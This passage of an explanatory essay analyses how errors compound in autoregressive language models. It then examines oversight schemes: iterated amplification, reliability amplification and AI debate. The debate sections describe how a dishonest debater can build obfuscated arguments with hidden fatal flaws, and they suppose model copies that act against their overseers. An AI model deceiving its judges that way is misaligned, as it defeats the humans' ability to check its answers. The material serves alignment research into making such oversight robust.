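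Key tokens in their sense are also not always the ones that determine whether the answer is right. Writing 3 + 4 = 8 can ruin a calculation even though the correct digit depends only on the few characters before it.

They also cite majority voting, which raised one model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 17.9 percentage points. They argue that if errors compounded uniformly, the result would be many failures instead of a better majority answer. But voting would also help under the product model. If 37% of attempts are flawless and the others go wrong in different ways, the right answer will usually be the most common.

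Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark, so they present the three growth patterns as arguments from supporting evidence, not as curves fitted to data. Their model shows that slower decay is possible, but it doesn't establish which pattern real language models follow.

### Learning only from good examples

A better case for the worry is based on how models learn. The LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* reproduces a summary by a user called Razied, who links LeCun's argument to a known problem in training by imitation. A learner that sees only correct behaviour gets no examples of how to recover from a mistake. Physics textbooks, for instance, rarely contain a page with an error followed by a page that corrects it.

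Ross and Bagnell (2010) analysed this problem in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Suppose a learner copies an expert driver and errs with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters. After one error, the car may drift to a part of the road the expert never visited, where the learner has no example to copy and may keep making errors until the end of the trip. Over T steps, the expected number of errors can therefore grow in proportion to εT².

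With a 0.1% error rate per step, a learner that recovers immediately makes an average of 0.1 errors in 100 steps, while one that never recovers makes about 4.9. Over 200 steps, the first averages 0.2 errors and the second about 19, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the errors of a learner that never recovers. Ross and Bagnell's result describes how much goes wrong after a first error, while LeCun's formula covers only whether an error occurs.

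In language models, the same problem is called exposure bias. During standard training, a model predicts each token from the correct preceding text, a method called teacher forcing. In use, it continues from its own text, including any mistakes. The running-total experiments showed such an effect in models that did not think before replying.

Razied also argued that a model's text must become exponentially less probable, compared with human text, as it gets longer, because if the two differ slightly at each token, the ratio of their probabilities after n tokens shrinks like exp(−nτ) for some positive τ. Another participant replied that improbable text need not be bad, since what matters is whether each step makes sense given the ones before. The sign of τ is also uncertain, because a model that always picks the most likely token can produce text that is more probable than typical human writing,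 though it is often duller.

### What later theory changed

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that pure imitation can do much better than the T² result suggests. They studied learners trained with logarithmic loss, which is also used to train language models to predict text. The lower the probability a learner gave to what the expert did, the larger the penalty. The sum of these penalties over a sequence measures how closely the learner's whole sequences resemble the expert's, not just its separate steps.

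For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove that the learner's shortfall is at most roughly proportional to

R × C / N,

where N is the number of demonstrations, C measures how many different rules the learner might have to choose between, and R is the largest total reward. If the learner gets one point for a correct final answer, R is 1 at any length. If it also uses the same rule at every step, so that C doesn't grow either, the bound does not depend on length at all. With a point for every step, the shortfall grows in proportion to T instead of T².

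This is compatible with the product model because longer demonstrations contain more steps to learn from. If doubling their length halves the error rate per step, the expected number of errors per sequence stays the same. The theorem therefore applies to learners trained on sequences as long as the ones they will produce, and doesn't guarantee that a model trained on short texts will stay accurate on long ones.

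The result also requires that the learner can represent the expert's behaviour exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that when it can't, a model trained by next-token prediction falls short of the best available model, in the worst case, by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the length of the text. Real language models cannot represent human writing perfectly, so some amplification of errors may remain, but this growth is far slower than exponential.

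Developers also no longer rely on imitation alone. In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own attempts and gets a reward for those that succeed. It therefore also trains on situations that its own mistakes created, which Razied thought no collection of human text could provide.

### Errors that training puts there

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that critics often confuse two problems. LeCun's argument is about generation, and he assumes that training has produced a next-token predictor that is accurate at almost every step. The other problem is that in some tasks, training fails to produce such a predictor.

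They demonstrate this with a simple puzzle. Several paths lead from a central point, and the model has to write out the one that ends at a given goal. Only the first step is difficult, because the model has to look ahead to see which path reaches the goal. After that, each point has only one possible successor.

With teacher forcing, the model never has to learn to look ahead. During training it sees the correct first steps of the path before it predicts the later ones, so it can get those right by following the line from the previous point. It still has to guess the first step. With five paths, the trained model chooses the right one about 20% of the time, and it follows whichever path it chose without error.

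The product model describes this failure poorly. Longer paths only add easy steps, so a language model could be right on nearly every token and still give the wrong answer four times in five. Lowering the average error rate would not help much. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that models could solve the puzzle when they wrote the path backwards from the goal, because no step then requires looking ahead. Training a model to predict several tokens at once, without showing it the correct earlier ones, also worked in some cases. Both remedies change what the model learns from but keep its architecture.

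### A proof of exponential decay

In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) states LeCun's argument more carefully. An output is acceptable if its distance from a reference answer is within a tolerance η. With a suitable measure of distance, paraphrases are at distance zero, so harmless differences in wording don't count as errors.

Suppose that at every step, as long as the output is still acceptable, there is a probability of at least ε that the next token alone would exceed the tolerance. Majumdar proves that an output of L tokens is then acceptable with probability at most

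γ(L) × exp(−εL),

where γ(L) is at most 1 and accounts for smaller errors that use up part of the tolerance. For 1,000 tokens and an ε of 0.1%, the limit is 37% at best.

The proof allows errors to depend on one another, but it assumes that extending two texts never brings them closer together, so later tokens cannot undo an earlier error. It also assumes a minimum risk ε at every step. LeCun's argument needs the same two premises. The theorem is useful because it allows for paraphrase and small slips, but it provides no evidence that either premise is true. The premise that later tokens cannot undo an error fails when a model writes "Sydney" and then corrects itself.

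Majumdar also argues that code should resist decay better than poetry. Each token of code depends mostly on its neighbours, which confines the damage from an error, whereas a change of tone or rhyme can affect a whole poem. The theorem supports a weaker contrast, in which γ(L) falls at least exponentially for poetry and no faster than exponentially for code. Majumdar notes that γ(L) can never fall faster than exponentially, so the difference depends on the constants, which the paper does not measure.

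A verifier also slows the decay if it periodically checks the text and repairs the errors it finds. Such verifiers are easier to build for code than for poetry, because a program can check syntax and types before the rest of the code is written.

### Long outputs that held up

In 2026, AI systems produced outputs that would have been ruled out by LeCun's formula at any ordinary error rate. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner had Anthropic's Claude translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The Zig version had about 535,000 lines, and the translation took 11 days with one engineer supervising. If the Rust version was about as long and any unrepaired error would have spoiled it, a 50% chance of success would have required an error rate of one in 770,000 lines.

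Claude almost certainly did not write code that reliably. The Rust compiler rejects many kinds of faulty code, and tests can compare the new program's behaviour with the original's, so the agents could find and fix errors. The port succeeded, but a working program can still contain bugs that nobody has noticed. The computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem met a stricter standard, because Lean had to accept every inference, but the agents made and corrected mistakes there too.

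These cases are strong evidence against the claim that the problem is "not fixable". The models were still autoregressive, and the repairs relied on compilers, tests and proof checkers that predate them. LeCun might answer that a model with a checker and repeated attempts is already a major redesign. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he acknowledged that a system can generate many candidates and select the best. He called this "horribly inefficient" compared with planning an answer first, but that is a much weaker claim than saying the problem can't be fixed.

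The same cases provide little evidence about text that nothing checks. A 500-page history written in one pass has no equivalent of a compiler to catch errors, so a false date on page 40 could remain and mislead the reader about everything that follows.

Some evidence comes from unchecked reasoning. When GPT-5 added up long lists of numbers, its effective error rate was about one in 9,750 additions. If it wrote at least ten tokens per addition, it made a fatal error at most about once in 100,000 tokens, which is compatible with accuracy decaying exponentially but very slowly.

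Miranda (2026), in the draft *Why Energy-Based Models?*, suggests that leading companies have simply used more data, computing power and training to lower the error rate until models can work for as long as users need. The draft's evidence is that people had to watch almost every step in 2022, while long agent runs are routine in 2026. This would fit LeCun's concession that training reduces e. But better recovery from errors could also have made runs longer, so their length alone can't show which explanation is right.

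### Would another kind of model escape?

A model must get all its tokens right, whatever order it produces them in. By the chain rule, any probability distribution over whole texts can be written as a product of next-token probabilities. A perfect next-token predictor would therefore produce perfect texts, while a model of another kind can still make errors if it is imperfect. An alternative to generating one token at a time could, however, let the model revise the text before committing to it.

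Diffusion language models start with a blank or scrambled text and fill in many tokens at once over several rounds. In *Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model*, Feng, Geng and colleagues (2025) proved that a common type, which fills in hidden tokens, can produce fluent text of any length in a fixed number of rounds. But if the whole sequence has to be correct, as in a chain of reasoning, the number of rounds must grow in proportion to the length in the worst case. The model chooses the tokens in each round independently of one another, so filling in too many at once produces contradictions.

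Energy-based models, which LeCun favours, give a whole answer a single score for how well it fits the question. Miranda points out that such a model doesn't commit to one token at a time, so it has no token-by-token errors to compound. But turning scores into probabilities means adding up a term for every possible text, and with 50,000 tokens to choose from, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens. An autoregressive model needs only 5 million terms for the same length. A system can avoid the sum by searching for an answer with a good score, but the search may fail to find one, and the score itself may be wrong. Longer answers have more places where a mistake can go undetected.

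LeCun's own design plans an answer as an abstract representation and then turns the plan into text. In the version he presented at MIT, an ordinary autoregressive decoder produces the text. The planning also has dependent steps, because the world model uses its prediction of one action's result to predict the result of the next. LeCun listed planning with inaccurate world models among the problems still to solve. His proposed hierarchy would help by shortening plans at the top level, where the plan for a trip from New York to Paris starts as two steps, getting to the airport and catching a plane. A robot can also observe the world after each action and correct its predictions, just as a coding agent can run its tests.

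Autoregressive and energy-based approaches may be less opposed than the original argument suggests. Miranda describes Lean's checker as a hand-built energy function because it scores a complete proof as either valid or invalid. By that description, the agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem already combined autoregressive generation with an energy-based check.

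## What does compounding mean for supervising AI through trees of subquestions?

Researchers have proposed two main ways of using factored cognition to supervise an AI system when nobody can check its whole answer. In one, the root answer depends on every piece. In the other, two AI systems argue, and a judge follows a single line of dispute down the tree.

### A person who can consult copies of themselves

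In 2016 Paul Christiano described an idealised tree called HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". A person answers a question with the help of a machine, which answers exactly as that person would if they also had the machine. The machine therefore acts as a copy of the person, and each copy can consult further copies without limit. Christiano thought this was the best available way to define a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely.

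Nobody could run a large tree of this kind with real people. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification, which trains models to imitate such a tree one level at a time. The researcher Beth Barnes explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the first model imitates a person doing small tasks, and the second imitates that person working with the first model, which amounts to a tree two levels deep. Each further round of training adds a level.

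People in such a tree ask subquestions because they can't work out the answers themselves, so they often can't check the answers they get back. The root answer may therefore depend on every answer used in the tree. Suppose each person asks three subquestions, needs all three answers to be right, and makes a mistake of their own 0.1% of the time. Even if training adds no errors, the first model is wrong 0.1% of the time, the second 0.4% and the sixth 31%. The sixth model answers in one step, but it has learned to reproduce the output of a 364-node tree, including its mistakes. Training on many similar questions might average out random slips, but it would preserve any misconception that the copies share.

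### Combining several unreliable copies

Christiano was less worried about arithmetic slips than about a copy that occasionally acts against the person's interests. Such a copy could mislead everyone above it in the tree, so it is reasonable to treat any failure as fatal. CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, gives an example in which a model behaves badly 1% of the time. If a larger system combines ten of its decisions and any failure spoils the result, the system fails 9.6% of the time.

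Christiano's proposed remedy, reliability amplification, combines several copies of a fallible policy into a more reliable one. Three copies discuss a decision, and each proposes an action. Each then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system picks at random among those with the most votes. If each copy is bad 1% of the time, independently of the others, at least two of the three are bad only 0.03% of the time.

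The harder case is when one copy is bad and two are good, which happens about 3% of the time. Picking a proposal at random would select the bad copy's in a third of these cases, leaving the failure rate at 1%. Any improvement therefore depends on how well the good copies recognise good proposals.

| How often two good copies prevail over a bad one | Failures per decision | Failures over ten decisions |
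|---|---|---|
| 67% (no better than chance) | 1% | 9.6% |
| 90% | 0.32% | 3.2% |
| 100% | 0.03% | 0.3% |

In iterated amplification, the vote has to offset the errors that each new level adds. Suppose each round combines ten decisions and then takes a vote in which two good copies always prevail. An initial failure rate of 0.1% rises to 1% when the decisions are combined, and the vote cuts it to 0.03%. An initial rate of 1% rises to 9.6%, and the vote only reduces it to 2.6%, so the failure rate keeps growing in later rounds. The initial rate must be below about 0.35% for errors to shrink, a threshold analogous to the noise thresholds for circuits. If the good copies prevail only 90% of the time, one vote per round cannot offset the tenfold increase, however low the initial rate.

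The scheme also needs several other conditions:

- The copies must fail independently, as in other voting schemes.
- Good copies must be able to agree. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and copies with different good answers can't reach a consensus, the failure rate stays at 1%.
- A bad copy must not be much more capable than the others, or it could win the argument.
- In a series of decisions, the copies need a shared plan, so that the others can continue if the copy whose plan they adopted later fails.

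Discussion also leaves each copy less time for the task. Christiano considered the approach plausible but uncertain, and warned that if it did not work, cascading failures could be fatal to the whole idea.

### Following one line of dispute

In AI debate, one system defends an answer and another attacks it. The defender splits its claim into subclaims, the attacker disputes one, and the defender splits that subclaim further. This continues until they reach a claim simple enough for a human to judge.

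If a claim is false and its split is sound, at least one subclaim must be false. A critic who can always identify a false subclaim can therefore lead the judge to a false leaf. In a tree with three subquestions per node and five levels below the root, the path from the root to that leaf has only 6 of the 364 nodes. A judge who is right 99% of the time would get all six right 94% of the time, compared with 2.6% for all 364.

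*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large change to a computer program. The critic claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The two sides trace the problem to a call to a software library, then to the library's documentation, and finally to the version in use, which is all the judge has to check.

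In theory, a judge can decide a debate by reading very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that if a debate of manageable length can settle a yes-or-no question, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length.

But the rest of the tree still matters, because the critic could have chosen any branch. An honest debater who gets 1% of claims wrong would make at least one error in 97% of 364-node arguments, and a skilled critic could steer the debate towards it. Debate greatly reduces how much the judge has to get right, but it requires the debaters to be very reliable.

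It also requires someone to find the faulty node. If a critic knows that one of the 243 leaves is false but has to guess at every level, a single debate has a 1 in 243 chance of reaching that leaf.

### Flaws that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates about physics questions between human debaters, with human judges. They had fixed several problems with the rules. For example, they added a form of cross-examination to stop debaters from changing the meaning of vague statements. But they found no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater builds an argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate.

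Suppose an argument has a thousand steps, each 99.9% likely to be correct. If errors are independent, the argument has a 63% chance of containing at least one error. Yet a critic who objects to any particular step will almost certainly be wrong.

An obfuscated argument can be worse than this calculation implies. Suppose both debaters know the conclusion is false because exactly one of the thousand steps is wrong, but they don't know which one. Each step is still 99.9% credible, but the chance of an error somewhere is now 100%. The steps have negative dependence, like the hundred files of which exactly one is corrupt, so judging them one at a time cannot reveal the problem.

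Barnes and Christiano show how to construct such an argument in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks an unrelated statement A that has an even chance of being true, and asserts "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second assertion is false; otherwise the first is. The debater can split each assertion again in a similar way, which gives four claims with exactly one false. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being the false one.

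Following one path doesn't help here. The critic has to choose between two branches ten times, and each choice is a coin toss.

An honest debater may also need a long argument in which every step matters. A dishonest critic can then reply that there must be a flaw somewhere, even if nobody can find it. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, the judge hears one side say it is sound and the other say it probably contains an error. Random checks would find no errors in the honest argument and almost none in the dishonest one. To have an even chance of finding a single false step in a thousand-step argument, the judge would have to check 500 steps.

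Barnes and Christiano believe they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they studied. Two of the honest arguments already had about 30 nodes with less than half of the tree written out. At the leaves, the debaters' probabilities differed by at most about four percentage points, roughly 100% against 96%. To favour the honest side, judges often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

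These were exploratory tests, and the researchers had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. The honest debaters might also have done better with arguments that relied on several independent lines of evidence.

Iterated amplification has the same weakness. A tree may include subquestions that the model can't answer, and a supervisor who doesn't unpack the whole tree can't always tell it from one with sound answers. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if random checks would expose its flaws, so the argument must be either small enough to search or robust enough to fail only when it has many flaws.

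### Estimating doubt without locating the error

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond with a protocol that doesn't require the critic to find the flaw. One system, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. The prover then chooses which subclaim to pursue and labels the estimator's probability as too high or too low. The prover is rewarded if it gets the direction right, and the reward is larger when the estimate is further off.

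Suppose a prover hides one false subclaim among three but doesn't know which it is. The estimator can give each a one-third chance of being false. If the prover does the same at every level, the estimator gives each leaf only a 1 in 243 chance of being false after five levels. The prover will usually pick a true leaf, where the estimate is off by less than half a percentage point, and so earns almost nothing. The estimator can still doubt the original claim without knowing where the error is.

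Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, on average over questions, an estimator can compete with a dishonest prover while using a comparable amount of computing. However, the bound on the estimator's computing grows with the number of subclaims per split, q. It contains a factor of 2^(3q), which becomes about two million times larger when q goes from three to ten. The theorem also shows only that a suitable estimator exists. The proof's procedure for constructing it needs the true answers, so nobody could run it in practice.

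An honest prover can win only with a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subanswer has at most a probability ε of being changed from its correct value,

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε,

regardless of how the changes depend on one another. An earlier preprint defined stability differently, which caused an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects it.

If a conclusion requires all q subclaims to be true, ρ equals q, by the same reasoning as Aksu's rule of adding up error rates. With 99 subclaims and a 1% error rate, the conclusion could be wrong up to 99% of the time. Suppose instead the question is whether most of 99 studies support a drug, and 66 do. Overturning the majority takes errors in 17 of those 66, about a quarter. At a 1% error rate, that can happen at most about 4% of the time, so ρ is close to 4.

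The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. This makes it safer but less useful, because it rejects a true claim if every argument the prover can find for it is unstable. Mathematical proofs are an example of unstable arguments, since every step has to hold. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking proofs with a proof checker such as Lean and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

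### The price of a fragile argument

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) simplified the approach. In its protocol, the critic first calculates how sensitive the prover's argument is to errors. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, the prover loses at once. Otherwise, the critic picks a subclaim at random, weighted toward those that matter more, and the debate continues from there. The critic has to understand how the argument fits together but doesn't need to know which subclaim is false.

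If a tree has d levels and the sensitivity at each level is at most ρ, a single debate exposes a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. Unlike the earlier guarantee, which holds only on average, this one holds for every question. The table shows this bound for a tree with five levels and 99 subclaims per split.

| Rule for combining 99 subclaims | Sensitivity (ρ) | Guaranteed chance of exposing a false answer |
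|---|---|---|
| All must be true | 99 | 1 in 9.5 billion |
| Majority, with 50 claimed true | 50 | 1 in 310 million |
| Majority, with 66 claimed true | 3.9 | 1 in 880 |
| Majority, with all 99 claimed true | 2.0 | 1 in 30 |

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, using people's verdicts without access to how they reach them. For the 364-node tree in which everything must be right, ρ is 3 and the guaranteed chance is 1 in 243, the same as guessing among the leaves. The protocol saves work only when the argument can tolerate errors.

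The theory also assumes that the judge is always right about the leaves. If the judge instead made random errors on 1% of them, an honest prover would lose about nine of 880 debates, while a dishonest one whose answer is exposed at the guaranteed rate would lose about ten. Telling the two apart could take tens of thousands of debates.

### What have experiments measured?

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train small Llama models in prover-estimator debate on questions about long passages, but the models did not learn to play it well. In the main run, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate, the subclaims drifted away from the claims they were meant to support. Guan and Hou do not consider this a refutation of the theory. They attribute the failure mainly to a mismatch between the theory's incentives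 and how models learn during training, though they acknowledge that small models and shallow trees probably contributed. They did not test for obfuscation.

Simpler debates with stronger models have worked better. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed a solution, a second agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged. On visual logic puzzles, judges were about 11 percentage points more accurate than without the second model, both when Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6 and when Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro. The weakest pairs of models did not clearly benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added little.

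Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges often just accepted the critic's view. In one pair of Qwen models, the judge's recall was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when it was wrong. Some of that gap may arise because critics tend to be wrong on harder questions. These debates had no tree of subclaims, so they don't show whether a judge could follow a dispute through many levels.

Evidence from people is also sparse. Ought ran experiments in which participants worked together on programming puzzles, and others in which they evaluated arguments about movie reviews one step at a time. Its project page describes both but gives no success rates for single pieces of work or for trees of different depths. EleutherAI's trial with GPT-3 reported accuracy by depth, but only for arithmetic with up to three levels of nesting.

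The labor required is one obstacle to measuring deep trees of human work. If each node takes a person 15 minutes, a single 364-node tree takes 91 hours. Estimating root accuracy to within about ten percentage points would take roughly a hundred trees, or more than four years of full-time work. Language models could do the same number of steps with little human labor, but someone would still need reliable answers to compare with theirs.

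Researchers could use smaller tests to roughly estimate the effective error rate per node. They could give people correct subanswers and measure how often people combine them wrongly, then plant a wrong subanswer and measure how often people notice it. These tests would miss errors that many workers share, and a planted mistake may be easier to spot than one that a dishonest system has deliberately hidden.
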